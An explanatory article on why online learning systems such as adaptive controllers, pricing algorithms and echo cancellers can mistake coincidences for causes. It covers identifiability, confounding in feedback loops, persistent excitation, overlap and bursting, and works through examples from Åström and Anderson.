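# Why AI systems that learn during operation can mistake coincidences for causes

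## What a system can and cannot learn from its own normal operation

An online learner keeps updating its model or its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) from data that arrive while it is in use. Examples include self-tuning controllers, pricing algorithms that revise their estimate of demand after every sale, and recommender systems that retrain on recent clicks. Most online learners operate in a closed loop, meaning that their actions depend on their observations and affect what they observe next, so they produce much of their own data. When such a system works well, its behaviour varies little, and data with little variation make it hard to tell which signals cause an outcome and which merely coincide with it.

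Engineers faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. Adaptive control is the study of controllers that adjust their own parameters during operation. It developed in the 1950s from work on autopilots for high-performance aircraft, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. Over the next three decades, researchers in the field worked out when such a controller learns the true properties of the machine it controls, and when it performs well without learning them. Statisticians and economists reached closely related results under other names.

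### A thermostat's log

A room thermostat is an everyday closed loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with a set value and turns the heating up or down to close the gap. Suppose it also tries to learn from its own log how much a unit of heat warms the room.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that fits this description. The controlled variable (here the temperature) is the sum of the controller's output (the heat) and a disturbance (the weather), and the controller keeps adjusting its output as long as any error remains. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable and −0.999 with the disturbance. Heat therefore looked unrelated to the temperature, which it directly causes, but strongly related to the weather, with which it has no direct link. Kennaway argues that this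 pattern persists with different parameters and more data, because a controller's purpose is to cancel disturbances.

A learner can misread this log in two ways. Both produce good predictions and a wrong estimate of heat's effect, so they look alike from outside, but they have different causes.

### Signals that always move together

Give the thermostat an outdoor sensor, so that its log contains the weather as well as the heat. The learner fits the model

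temperature = a · heat + b · weather,

where the true values are a = 1 and b = 1. The vector of signals from which a model predicts an outcome, here heat and weather, is the regressor. Since heat is almost exactly minus the weather, the right-hand side is almost exactly (b − a) · weather. The log determines b − a very well and says next to nothing about a or b separately. The true model fits. So does a model with a = b = 0, in which neither the heating nor the weather has any effect on the room, and so does one with a = b = 5. If the correlation were exactly −1, no quantity of data could decide between them.

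A parameter or effect is identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949. As *A general theory of identification* (2020) recounts, he distinguished the ordinary uncertainty of small samples from identification, which concerns "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". An effect is identifiable, under given assumptions, if any two models that satisfy those assumptions and imply the same data also give the same effect. *What can be estimated?* (2019) takes this definition, now standard in causal inference, from the work of Judea Pearl. With a perfect mirror image in the log, the thermostat's two effects fail this test. With a correlation of −0.999 they narrowly pass, but *What can be estimated?* warns that an identifiable effect may still be impossible to estimate in practice.

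*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) gives an example from education, using a model in which practice builds a student's mastery and forgetting erodes it. If all the practice has the same intensity, the data cannot determine the parameters that describe the response to practice. Two different intensities make the parameters identifiable, but the possible error grows without limit as the intensities get closer. The method recovered the parameters exactly under a practice schedule designed to meet the conditions for identifiability, but its estimates degenerated on observational data. The paper concludes that the implausible estimates common in this field result from experimental design, and that a more powerful model would not fix them.

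### A hidden common cause

Without the outdoor sensor, the log contains only heat and temperature, and the learner regresses one on the other. The weather affects the temperature directly and also affects the heat, because the thermostat responds to it. This is confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes an action or signal correlate with an outcome in a way that its own effect doesn't fully explain. Control engineers know it as a central difficulty of learning from closed loops. Abdalmoaty (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, describes how feedback makes a system's measured input correlate with its measured output through unmeasurable disturbances.

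The size of the error is easy to work out. Let the temperature be y = b·u + d, where u is the heat, d is the weather and the true effect b is 1. As data accumulate, the regression of y on u converges to

b + cov(u, d) / var(u).

If the controller cancels the weather almost perfectly, u is close to −d, the second term is close to −1, and the estimate converges to about 0. The figures from Kennaway's simulation imply a slope of roughly 0.0001. A weaker thermostat produces an even worse estimate. If it offsets only half of each cold spell, then u = −d/2, the room is coldest when the heating runs hardest, and the estimate converges to −1, which wrongly implies that heating cools the room.

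More data do not correct a confounded estimate. They narrow its error bars around the wrong number, which makes the mistake look more certain. When signals move together, by contrast, the error bars are wide and the estimates can depend on where the learner started. Checking the heat signal would not raise suspicion either, because the heat varied a great deal.

With the outdoor sensor, the weather is in the log and is no longer a hidden common cause, but the log now has two signals that are nearly impossible to tell apart. Measuring more may help very little in a tightly controlled system, though it is often the first remedy that comes to mind for confounding.

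### What a probe supplies

A probe is a change that the system makes to its actions, and records, in order to learn. For example, the thermostat could occasionally toss a coin and add a little heat on heads, whatever the temperature.

When signals move together, the probe helps by adding variation. Heat now sometimes rises when the weather has not changed, so the learner can see how the temperature responds. Variation in the regressor that lets a learner separate one influence from another is called excitation.

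Extra variation alone does little to reduce confounding. Let the heat be u = −d + p, where the probe p has a tenth of the standard deviation of the weather d. The plain regression now converges to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, which is hardly closer to the true value of 1 than it was without the probe. The confounding can be removed because the coin tosses are independent of the weather and of everything else that affects the room. The learner has a record of the tosses, so it can compare the temperature after heads with the temperature after tails. The weather averages out of that comparison, leaving the effect of the heat. Statisticians call a signal used in this way an instrument. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) requires the injected signal to be independent of the noise but correlated with the total input.

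Even a probe chosen by coin flip has to be faster than the loop's own response, because the thermostat will cancel a slow probe just as it cancels a slow change in the weather. The probe also makes the room slightly too warm or too cold. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict between learning and control in 1960 under the name dual control. As Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise it, a good control action must both probe and be cautious, and too much of either interferes with the other.

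### How much variation is enough

For models that are linear in their parameters there is an exact condition. Write φₖ for the regressor at time k, as a column vector. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α above zero such that, for every starting time t,

φₜφₜᵀ + φₜ₊₁φₜ₊₁ᵀ + … + φₜ₊ᴛφₜ₊ᴛᵀ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025) use this form in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. In words: in every time window of some fixed length, the regressor varies by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

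A "direction" is a weighted combination of the signals, with the weights given by a unit vector v. The matrix inequality means that, for every v, the sum of the squares of vᵀφ over the window is at least α. The smallest such sum is the smallest eigenvalue of the summed matrix, reached when v is the corresponding eigenvector, so the condition is equivalent to that eigenvalue being at least α. When there are two or more signals, a single observation can never meet the condition because it covers only one direction, so the observations within a window have to point in different directions.

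The condition must hold in every window because a learner that never stops updating needs the variation to continue. Borghesi and colleagues distinguish it from a similar condition, well known since work by Jan Willems and others in 2005, which requires only that one finite stretch of data cover all directions. That is enough to fit a model once.

Two signals with a variance of one and a correlation of 0.99 show how the condition can fail in practice while every individual signal looks lively. Averaged over time, φφᵀ is a two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are

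- 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, for the direction in which both signals rise together;
- 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, for the direction in which one rises while the other falls.

In a least-squares fit, the variance of an estimate along each of these directions is inversely proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. The data therefore give a good estimate of the sum of the two effects, but the estimate of their difference has 199 times the variance. The estimate of either effect alone has about 50 times the variance it would have if the signals were uncorrelated, so a year of such data gives about the same precision as a week of uncorrelated data.

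*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured how much a monitoring task suffers when signals change together. The method relies on known changes in the strength of several feedback loops, and in the paper's application, product launches make all of these strengths rise at once. The paper compared signals that rose together with signals that switched independently, keeping the variance of each signal the same. The condition number, which measures how unevenly the data cover the different directions, was about 247 when the signals rose together and about 12 when they switched independently. One type of detector had nearly twice the false-alarm rate when the signals rose together.

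In the thermostat's log, the correlation between heat and weather was −0.999, so the correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.999 and 0.001. The smaller eigenvalue belongs to the sum of heat and weather, which is the room temperature in Kennaway's model. The learner most needs data on how this temperature varies, but the controller holds it nearly constant, and better control makes the eigenvalue smaller.

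The condition goes back to Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1967), first presented in 1965. According to Gevers in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, that paper already contained excitation conditions on the input signal. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Morgan and Narendra, Anderson, and Kreisselmeier proved that conditions of this kind make an adaptive system's estimates converge. During the 1980s, researchers restated the requirement for the external command signal, which an engineer can choose directly, as Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues point out in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015).

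### Why accurate prediction stops learning

It seems natural to expect that a learner with wrong parameters will sooner or later make wrong predictions and correct itself. The usual update rule shows why this need not happen. Let the true outcome be y = θ*ᵀφ and the prediction ŷ = θᵀφ, where θ* contains the true effects and θ the current estimates. The prediction error is then

e = ŷ − y = (θ − θ*)ᵀφ.

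Gradient descent on the squared error, the basic rule in adaptive control and in the training of neural networks alike, changes the estimates by

θ ← θ − γeφ,

with a small step size γ. The error e multiplies the entire correction, so when e is zero the estimates stay where they are. And e is zero whenever the parameter error θ − θ* is at right angles to the regressor. It does not have to be zero itself.

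Suppose two signals are always equal, but only the first affects the outcome, with a true effect of 1. A learner that starts with estimates of (0, 0) for the two effects changes both by the same amount at each step and stops at (0.5, 0.5). Its predictions are perfect, but it wrongly attributes half of the effect to the second signal. A learner that starts from (−3, 3) stops at (−2.5, 3.5), also with perfect predictions. Their predictions differ only when the signals do. If the first signal is 1 and the second is 0, the outcome is 1, but the two learners predict 0.5 and −2.5.

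Each update shrinks only the part of the parameter error that lies along the current regressor. Persistence of excitation ensures that the updates reach every part of the error over time. For the continuous-time version of the rule, Jenkins and colleagues prove that a bounded, persistently exciting regressor drives the parameter error to zero exponentially fast. Other things being equal, the guaranteed reduction per window is proportional to α², where α is the level of excitation, so halving the excitation cuts the guaranteed reduction to a quarter. They caution that in a closed loop the regressor depends on the learner's own state, and no choice of command signal guarantees the same speed from all starting points. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow far from the correct parameters.

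Excitation can also fade because the system succeeds. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the example of a system whose state decays to zero. The model's state decays to zero too, so the gap between them closes and the estimated parameter settles at a wrong value. With one parameter, if the regressor starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the step size is 0.5, the prediction error goes to zero but about 42% of the initial parameter error remains permanently.

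Control theorists have often treated it as good news that a controller can follow its commands without having learned the true parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that this makes safe behaviour possible before learning is complete. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard theorem. For an idealised system without disturbances, it guarantees only that the performance error goes to zero and the parameter error stays bounded. In a real system, small disturbances can slowly push the estimates along directions that the data do not constrain, which is called parameter drift. After a long quiet period, this drift can cause bursting, a sudden and temporary spell of large errors.

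Good performance can hide changes in the world as well as errors in the model. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) uses the term "dormant fault" for a mechanism that has physically degraded but whose data look normal because the current policy does not exercise it. The paper's remedy is to make test movements that target particular mechanisms. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) builds a related check into an AI agent that designs experiments and fits models to the results. Such an agent may stop improving because its way of observing cannot determine one of the model's parameters, in which case further search will not find it. Low prediction error does not show whether the data can identify the model, so the agent tests this before deciding what to do next.

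### Overlap, the counterpart for separate actions

Many online learners choose from a list, such as a set of prices, articles or medical treatments. For them the counterpart of persistent excitation is overlap (also called positivity): every relevant action has some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) states it as

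π₀(a | x) ≥ ε for some ε above zero,

where π₀(a | x) is the probability that the policy which collected the data takes action a in situation x. The number ε plays the part of α. If ε is 0.01, then 10,000 occurrences of a situation yield about 100 observations of the rarest action. If the policy never takes an action, a million occurrences yield none.

A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best current estimate and never experiments, violates overlap by design. Cutting back on experiments too fast can be as bad as running none. Nar and Sastry give the example of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with different average payouts. A player who too quickly abandons the machine that has paid less on average so far may never discover that it is the better one.

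Overlap can also fail for reasons other than greedy action selection. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists three other causes: actions on a continuous scale, which no data set can cover completely; situations described by very many variables; and options that people left out for ethical or cost reasons or by oversight. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) identifies nearly deterministic treatment rules and very rare treatment sequences as signs of poor overlap in medical records.

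Researchers who estimate effects from such records usually assume overlap and unconfoundedness, the absence of a hidden common cause. Together these assumptions rule out the thermostat's two failures, and as with the thermostat, making one more plausible can make the other less so. Unconfoundedness becomes more believable as the records include more of what the decision-maker knew. But if the records explain the decision completely and the decision-maker follows a fixed rule, patients with identical records all received the same treatment, so overlap fails and there are no differently treated patients to compare. A randomised choice with a recorded probability satisfies both assumptions, but it sometimes means taking an action that looks inferior.

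The nine cases that follow begin with a controller with a single parameter to learn and end with language models that developers update from their users' behaviour. Each case covers what the system could not learn from normal operation, how the error was discovered, and what deliberate probing can guarantee and what its drawbacks are.

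## A controller that attributes a constant disturbance to the wrong parameter

A learner can settle on a false cause even in a loop with one output, one parameter to learn and one constant missing from its model. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, uses such a loop to explain how an adaptive controller can hold its target exactly and still be close to a burst. The process is

y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t),

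where y is the output, u is the controller's action, θ₀ is the unknown factor by which the output carries over from one step to the next, and a is a constant disturbance. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analyse almost the same loop and give a practical source for the constant: a misaligned actuator that adds the same bias to every action.

The learner's model has no such term:

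y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + u(t).

The controller trusts this model. To bring the output to a constant target y₀, it chooses

u(t) = −θ̂(t)·y(t) + y₀,

where θ̂ is the current estimate of θ₀. If the model were right and the estimate exact, this action would cancel the carry-over and put the output on target in one step. After each step the learner corrects its estimate by

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + γ·y(t)·e(t) / (α + y(t)²),

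where e(t) = y(t+1) − θ̂(t)·y(t) − u(t) is the outcome minus the prediction. This is the gradient rule of the previous section, except that the division by α + y² keeps large outputs from causing huge corrections. The step size is γ, and α is a small positive constant.

### The resting point

If we substitute the controller's action into the model, the predicted output is the target, y₀, at every step. The prediction error, y(t+1) − y₀, is therefore also the distance from the target. Learning stops once the output reaches the target and stays there.

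With the controller in place, the output follows

y(t+1) = (θ₀ − θ̂(t))·y(t) + a + y₀.

At rest the output equals y₀, so (θ₀ − θ̂)·y₀ + a must be zero, which gives

θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀.

The output is exactly right even though the estimate is wrong by a/y₀. With Åström's values of θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the learner settles on an estimate of 2.4. The controller's action is then −2.4 + 1 = −1.4, and the next output is 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 1, as predicted.

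A controller that knew the true value of 1.5 but not the disturbance would do worse. It would cancel the carry-over correctly but leave the disturbance of 0.9 uncorrected, which would hold the output at 1.9. If the learner starts from 1.5, it measures an output above the target and raises its estimate. This brings the output closer to the target, even though the estimate is now further from the true value.

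### Why the output cannot reveal the mistake

While the output stays at 1, a constant push of 0.9 and an extra carry-over of 0.9·y are equal at every step. The learner has a parameter for the carry-over but none for the push, so it attributes the whole push to the carry-over. The regularity it finds is real, since the next output exceeds the action by 2.4 every time, but it depends on the controller keeping the output at 1.

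Changing the target would expose the error, because a true property of the process would not depend on the target. At a target of 2 the learner would settle on 1.5 + 0.45 = 1.95, and at a target of 0.5 it would move toward 3.3.

Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Adaptive Control* that a constant signal is persistently exciting of order 1, which means that it can determine only one parameter. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives an example with two unknown parameters and a constant input. Only the estimate of the steady-state gain, the ratio of settled output to input, is correct. Separating the two parameters requires a varying input, such as a sine wave.

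Åström's learner has only one parameter, however, so its model passes the test for persistence of excitation. Its regressor is y, which equals 1 at every step, so the sum of squares over any window is well above zero. If a were zero, this constant target would be enough for the estimate to converge to the true value, as España and Praly note for the ideal case. The second direction, in which the data do not vary, appears only when the regressor includes the constant.

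A wrong model does not always lead to bad control. Bernhardsson and Åström describe a self-tuning controller whose model sets the effect of an input at 1 when the true effect is 3, and leaves out a correlation in the noise. If its estimates converge, the controller still reaches the control law with the smallest possible output variance. In Åström's loop, the false estimate also produces the right output, but it makes the controller overreact.

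### How the error weakens the loop

Suppose something knocks the output slightly off target. To see what follows, write δy and δθ for small deviations from the resting point and keep only the terms proportional to them. The two equations become

- δy(t+1) = −(a/y₀)·δy − y₀·δθ
- δθ(t+1) = −[γa/(α + y₀²)]·δy + (1 − g)·δθ, where g = γy₀²/(α + y₀²).

The four coefficients form a matrix whose determinant is

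−(a/y₀)(1 − g) − y₀·γa/(α + y₀²) = −a/y₀ + (a/y₀)g − (a/y₀)g = −a/y₀.

The step size and α cancel out. The determinant equals the error in the estimate, apart from its sign. It is also the product of the two eigenvalues, the factors by which the deviations grow or shrink at each step. The first equation shows why the error matters. With learning switched off, an output 0.1 too high would be 0.09 too low at the next step and 0.081 too high at the step after that, whereas with a correct estimate it would be back on target at once.

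The resting point is stable if both eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. For a two-by-two matrix with trace S and determinant P, this requires P < 1, 1 − S + P > 0 and 1 + S + P > 0. Here S = 1 − a/y₀ − g. The first condition gives a/y₀ > −1, the second reduces to g > 0, which always holds, and the third gives the upper limit. The stable range is therefore

−1 < a/y₀ < 1 − γy₀² / (2(α + y₀²)).

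With γ = α = 0.1 and y₀ = 1, the upper limit on the disturbance is 1 − 0.1/2.2, or about 0.955. Åström's disturbance of 0.9 is just below it. The eigenvalues are about 0.953 and −0.944, so after a small perturbation the output would alternate above and below the target for dozens of steps. A disturbance above the limit would make the loop unstable, although the equilibrium output would be just as accurate.

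Whether a disturbance crosses the limit depends on the ratio of the disturbance to the target, a/y₀, so ever smaller disturbances are enough as the target approaches zero. España and Praly point out that an adaptive regulator normally works with a small target and a small disturbance, and that its behaviour can change drastically under those conditions.

### Beyond the limit

Åström simulated the unstable case for 2,000 steps as an example of bursting that can occur without noise. España and Praly divide the cycle into four stages: drift, explosion, reinjection and implosion. Iterating the two closed-loop equations with a = 1.2 and everything else unchanged shows how each stage leads to the next. At the resting point, the estimate is now 2.7.

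During the drift, the output lies above the target and the learner keeps raising its estimate. The estimate starts at the true value of 1.5 and climbs by about 0.04 per step at first, while the output falls from 2.2 towards 1. When the estimate passes 2.5, the output is only about 10% above the target, and performance has improved steadily by the controller's own measure.

When the estimate is above 2.5, it exceeds the true value by more than 1, so the controller turns each deviation into a larger one in the opposite direction. These growing swings are the explosion. If a small knock moves the output from 1 to 1.1 when the estimate is 2.7, the next outputs are 0.88, 1.15, 0.81, 1.24, 0.70, 1.37, 0.51, 1.59, 0.16, 2.00, −0.53, 2.88, −0.75 and 2.93. At first each swing is about a quarter larger than the one before.

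The large swings then correct part of the error. When the output is far from 1, a constant push and an extra carry-over no longer have the same effect, and the carry-over dominates. The learner's estimate drops from 2.86 to 2.21 in five steps (the reinjection). With the estimate back below 2.5, the controller shrinks deviations again and the output settles (the implosion). But the model still has no term for the constant, so the drift resumes, and the output falls below zero again about 30 steps after the first time.

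The burst supplies the variation that the learner lacked in quiet operation, but only while the controller is performing worst. When signals are small or adaptation is slow, the drift takes much longer than the other stages, and España and Praly describe bursts separated by very long quiet periods. Åström explains that the loop recovers each time because the missing term makes the resting point unstable, but the ordinary dynamics dominate far from that point and pull the system back.

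The long-run behavior depends on the signs of the target and the disturbance. For small disturbances, España and Praly show that the output stays bounded if the two have the same sign, and they conjecture that the bursts gradually give way to a steady alternation between two values. If the signs are opposite and the disturbance is the larger of the two, some trajectories grow without limit.

### Probing with an incomplete model

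The obvious remedy is to make the output vary on purpose. Suppose the controller adds a small random probe to its actions, and the learner fits its one-parameter model by least squares to a long record. For each step it computes z = y(t+1) − u(t), which in truth equals θ₀·y + a plus noise, and chooses the θ̂ that best fits z = θ̂·y. With enough data the estimate converges to

E[y·z] / E[y²] = θ₀ + a·E[y] / E[y²],

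provided the noise is independent of the current output. With a constant output of 1, the error is 0.9, as before. If the probe makes the output vary around 1 with a variance of 0.01, then E[y²] = 1.01 and the error is 0.9/1.01, or about 0.89. The probe has removed 1% of it.

A larger probe would remove more of the error, but reducing the error to 0.05 would require an output variance of 17, or a standard deviation about four times the target. The error disappears completely only if the output averages zero, but the controller is supposed to hold the output at 1.

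Praly (1988), in *Oscillatory Behaviour and Fixes in Adaptive Linear Control*, tested this kind of remedy on a similar loop with a target of zero. A periodic probe stopped the self-oscillations only if it was strong enough relative to the disturbance, so choosing its size required knowing an upper bound on the disturbance. Even then, the estimate settled above the true value. Praly concludes that the probe replaces self-oscillations with forced oscillations and the loop settles faster but performs worse.

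Engineers knew the general rule by then. Wittenmark (1986), in *On the Role of Filters in Adaptive Control*, states that if the set of models contains the true system, the estimates converge to the true parameters under weak conditions. Otherwise, the estimates are biased, and the bias depends on the input and other design choices. The learner then finds the best approximation for the input it happened to receive. In Åström's loop, that approximation works near an output of 1.

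Later theory has often avoided this problem by assuming that the true system is among the candidate models. In *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026) note that recent work on choosing from a finite list of models, including work on experiment design, relied on this assumption. They study the case in which the list contains only approximations, which they consider more realistic in many applications.

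### Adding the missing constant

A learner with a second parameter can fit z = θ·y + c, where c is a constant, so its regressor is the pair (y, 1). In *A Priori Integral Persistent Excitation in Conservative Polynomial ODEs with Higher-Order Interactions* (2026), the excitation condition for such a regressor is that the signals must not stay on any one flat surface, wherever that surface lies. For a single signal, a flat surface is a single value, so the output y must keep moving away from any fixed level.

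The same condition follows from the averaged matrix of the previous section, which for this regressor has the entries E[y²], E[y], E[y] and 1. Its determinant is E[y²] − E[y]², the variance of the output. If the output is constant, the determinant is zero and the data determine only the sum θ + c = 2.4. Both parameters are identifiable as soon as the output varies. The least-squares slope is then the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of y, and it converges to θ₀ because a constant has zero covariance with y.

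The remedy needs both the probe and the extra term:

| Model | Output held at 1 | Output varied around 1 (standard deviation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a constant | θ̂ = 2.4 | θ̂ ≈ 2.39 |
| With a constant | any pair with θ̂ + ĉ = 2.4 | θ̂ = 1.5, ĉ = 0.9 |

The table gives the limits for unlimited data. For a finite record of n steps, the standard error of the slope is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s that of the output. If both are 0.1, the standard error is 1/√n, and reaching 0.05 takes about 400 samples. This calculation counts only the variation from the probe, so halving the probe would raise the requirement to 1,600 samples.

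The probe moves the output off target by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1. This adds an average of 0.01 to the squared error at each step, or 4 over the 400 steps, which is about as much as the squared error of 3.7 from the single output of 2.93 in the burst described above. Once the learner has both parameters, the controller can subtract the disturbance directly and use the correct carry-over, so a knock no longer sets off alternating swings.

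The controller can also reduce the probe over time. According to *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026), the estimates cannot converge if the probe fades too early, so it must fade no faster than they converge. The paper ties the probe's size to the covariance from recursive least squares, a running measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters, and shows that the probe can vanish while the estimates converge to the true values. The controller learns more slowly than it would with a constant probe, but the probe doesn't disturb the system permanently.

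The schedule would not protect a learner whose model lacks the constant, because probing cannot guarantee the right answer if the model cannot represent it. In ordinary least squares, this covariance depends on the regressors and not on whether the model is right. The one-parameter learner's estimate would therefore appear to grow more precise at every step, and the learner would reduce its probe while the estimate remained near 2.39.

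Engineers can sometimes avoid estimating the constant. Wittenmark recommends filtering constant levels out of the data before estimation and letting an integrator in the controller, a term that accumulates past errors, cancel the disturbance. The simplest such filter in Åström's loop takes the difference between successive steps, which removes the constant a. When the output is steady, these differences are all zero, so the learner makes no correction and no longer mistakes the constant for a carry-over. It still needs the output to vary in order to learn θ₀.

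Both remedies require the engineer to know what kind of disturbance the model is missing. Praly reached the same conclusion about controllers with a built-in model of the disturbance. A nearly correct model improved performance, but eliminating the self-oscillations completely required a perfect one. A constant is easy to add, but a drifting disturbance, or a response that the model omits, needs a different term.

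### Probing at a frequency the model gets wrong

Dynamics omitted from the model can make the estimate drift even when the data vary in every direction. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) analyse a learner that adjusts its parameters very slowly in an otherwise stable system. A response H relates the parameter error to the measured error, scaling and delaying each sine wave by an amount that depends on its frequency. Earlier convergence proofs required H to delay no frequency by more than a quarter of a cycle. Small time lags that the model ignores are enough to violate this requirement.

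For a single parameter, let φ(t) be the regressor and v(t) the same signal after it has passed through H. If the estimate is too high by a small amount d, the measured error is approximately d·v(t). Under the gradient rule, the average correction is proportional to −d times the average of φ·v, so d shrinks if that average is positive and grows if it is negative. Persistence of excitation guarantees that the average of φ² is positive, but it does not guarantee that the average of φ·v is positive.

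The boundary between stable and unstable adaptation can be calculated when the regressor is a sum of sine waves. Each frequency contributes its energy multiplied by the real part of H, which turns negative once the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle. For H(s) = 1/(1+s)², a response with two equal lags, the real part at frequency ω is (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)², which is 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and −0.12 at ω = 2. If the command signal varies at ω = 0.5 and the engineer adds a probe signal at ω = 2, adaptation becomes unstable once the probe has more than four times the energy of the command. Reducing the step size does not help, because it slows the drift without changing its direction.

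Kokotovic and colleagues stress that their result is local when applied to adaptive control. It relies on the regressor being independent of the learner's estimates, which is valid only near a given trajectory, so it can be used to identify the start of a slow drift but not to follow the burst that may come later. They suggest filtering the signals to suppress the frequencies at which H has a negative real part, which requires knowing roughly where those frequencies are. The thermostat in the previous section needed a probe too fast for the loop to cancel. In a system with unmodelled lags, the probe's speed also has an upper limit, which may take separate tests to find.

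## Adaptive controllers and echo cancellers that failed in sudden bursts

Bursts were first noticed in working equipment. Morris and colleagues (1977) and Fortescue and colleagues (1981) reported self-tuning controllers that ran well for long periods, perhaps a week, then oscillated and recovered. Such a fault is hard to trace because the controller may be working normally again by the time anyone examines it.

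Echo cancellers on short telephone circuits showed the same pattern. They suppressed echoes for long periods and occasionally produced wildly oscillating signals. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) traced the problem to an imbalance of excitation and a feedback loop around the adaptive filter.

The control theorist Brian Anderson published an explanation of sudden bursts in adaptive controllers in 1985 and returned to it in a 2005 review of failures in the field. España and Praly credit him as the first to show that disturbances can cause explosive transients in an adaptive system even though its signals stay bounded.

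### Two estimates that wander together

Anderson's example is a process with an output y, an input u and two unknown parameters:

ẏ + cy = bu,

where ẏ is the rate of change of y. The controller has estimates ĉ and b̂. It is meant to return the output to a constant target r at a chosen rate d, so that ẏ = −d(y − r). If the estimates are correct, the following action achieves this:

u = [(ĉ − d)·y + d·r] / b̂.

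Once the loop has settled, ẏ is zero and the process equation reduces to cy = bu. From a constant input, therefore, we can learn only the ratio b/c. Every pair of estimates with the right ratio predicts the output perfectly, and on a graph these pairs form a straight line through the origin. Small disturbances can move the estimates a long way along this line, because the predictions are the same everywhere on it.

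To see why this matters, substitute the controller's action into the true process and use ĉ/b̂ = c/b. The result is

ẏ = −(bd/b̂)·(y − r).

The output's equilibrium is exactly on target for any estimates on the line except the origin, where the control action is undefined. The estimate b̂ affects only whether and how fast the output returns to the target. This depends on the closed-loop pole, the exponential rate at which a deviation grows or shrinks. The intended pole is −d, but the actual pole is −bd/b̂.

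Let b = c = 1 and d = 2. If b̂ is 2, deviations shrink at a rate of 1, half as fast as intended. If b̂ has drifted to −0.5, deviations grow at a rate of 4, and one of 0.001 reaches 1 in about 1.7 time units. In a real process, instability would probably start before b̂ changed sign, because the controller's gain grows without limit as b̂ approaches zero, and at high gain even small lags that the model omits can destabilise the loop.

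The instability then repairs the estimates. The model predicts a rate of change of −d(y − r), so the prediction error is

d(b/b̂ − 1)·(y − r),

which is zero on target for any b̂. With b̂ = −0.5, it is six times the deviation in size. As the output runs away, the error grows with it. The input and output are no longer constant, so the data now distinguish b from c. The estimates move back towards the true values, b̂ recovers the right sign, and the loop settles. Then the wandering begins again.

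In Åström's one-parameter loop, the model lacked a constant, which pushed the estimate in a definite direction. Anderson's model has the correct form, but its estimates can still drift with a little noise and a long enough quiet period.

### How forgetting makes the estimator over-sensitive

Many controllers discount old data so that they can follow changes in the process. In recursive least squares, the usual method is a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. The estimator keeps a running matrix of the information in its data,

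R(t) = λR(t−1) + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ,

where φ is the regressor, and scales its corrections by the inverse of R. In directions that the data cover, new information replaces what the estimator discards. In a direction without excitation, the information shrinks by the factor λ at every step, so the gain grows by 1/λ. With λ = 0.99, which gives the estimator a memory of about 100 steps, 1,000 quiet steps increase the gain about 23,000-fold.

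Engineers call this growth in gain estimator wind-up. After a long quiet period, a small disturbance can move the estimates far along Anderson's line in a few steps. The gain grows fastest when control is good, because the regressor then varies least. The gain of a plain gradient rule doesn't grow this way, but its estimates can still drift slowly.

Fortescue and colleagues proposed a variable forgetting factor that moves towards 1 when prediction errors are small, so the estimator discards old data mainly when new data do not fit its predictions. This limits wind-up in quiet periods. However, the size of an error does not show whether the process has changed or a disturbance has occurred, so a large disturbance can make the estimator discard good data.

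### An echo canceller inside a feedback loop

A local telephone line carries both directions of a call on one pair of wires, while a long-distance circuit uses a separate pair for each direction. A circuit called a hybrid joins the two. Part of the voice arriving from the far end leaks through the near-end hybrid and returns as an echo to the person who spoke. An echo canceller is an adaptive filter that learns how the hybrid leaks, predicts the echo from the incoming signal and subtracts the prediction from the outgoing signal.

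*Apparatus and method for reducing the risk of undesirable parameter drift* (Andre, 1995), a patent assigned to Ericsson, explains how this arrangement produces bursts. The hybrid at the far end leaks too, so some of what remains on the outgoing line after the subtraction comes back in the incoming signal. The filter's output therefore affects its input.

An echo canceller's filter adjusts its coefficients to minimise the correlation between the incoming signal and the outgoing residual. This works if any remaining correlation is due to uncancelled echo. But the near-end speaker's voice is in the outgoing residual directly and, after a round trip, in the incoming signal too. The voice is therefore a hidden common cause, or confounder, of the two signals. The correlation persists even when the filter cancels the echo perfectly, so the update rule moves the coefficients away from their correct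 values until the whole loop oscillates by itself.

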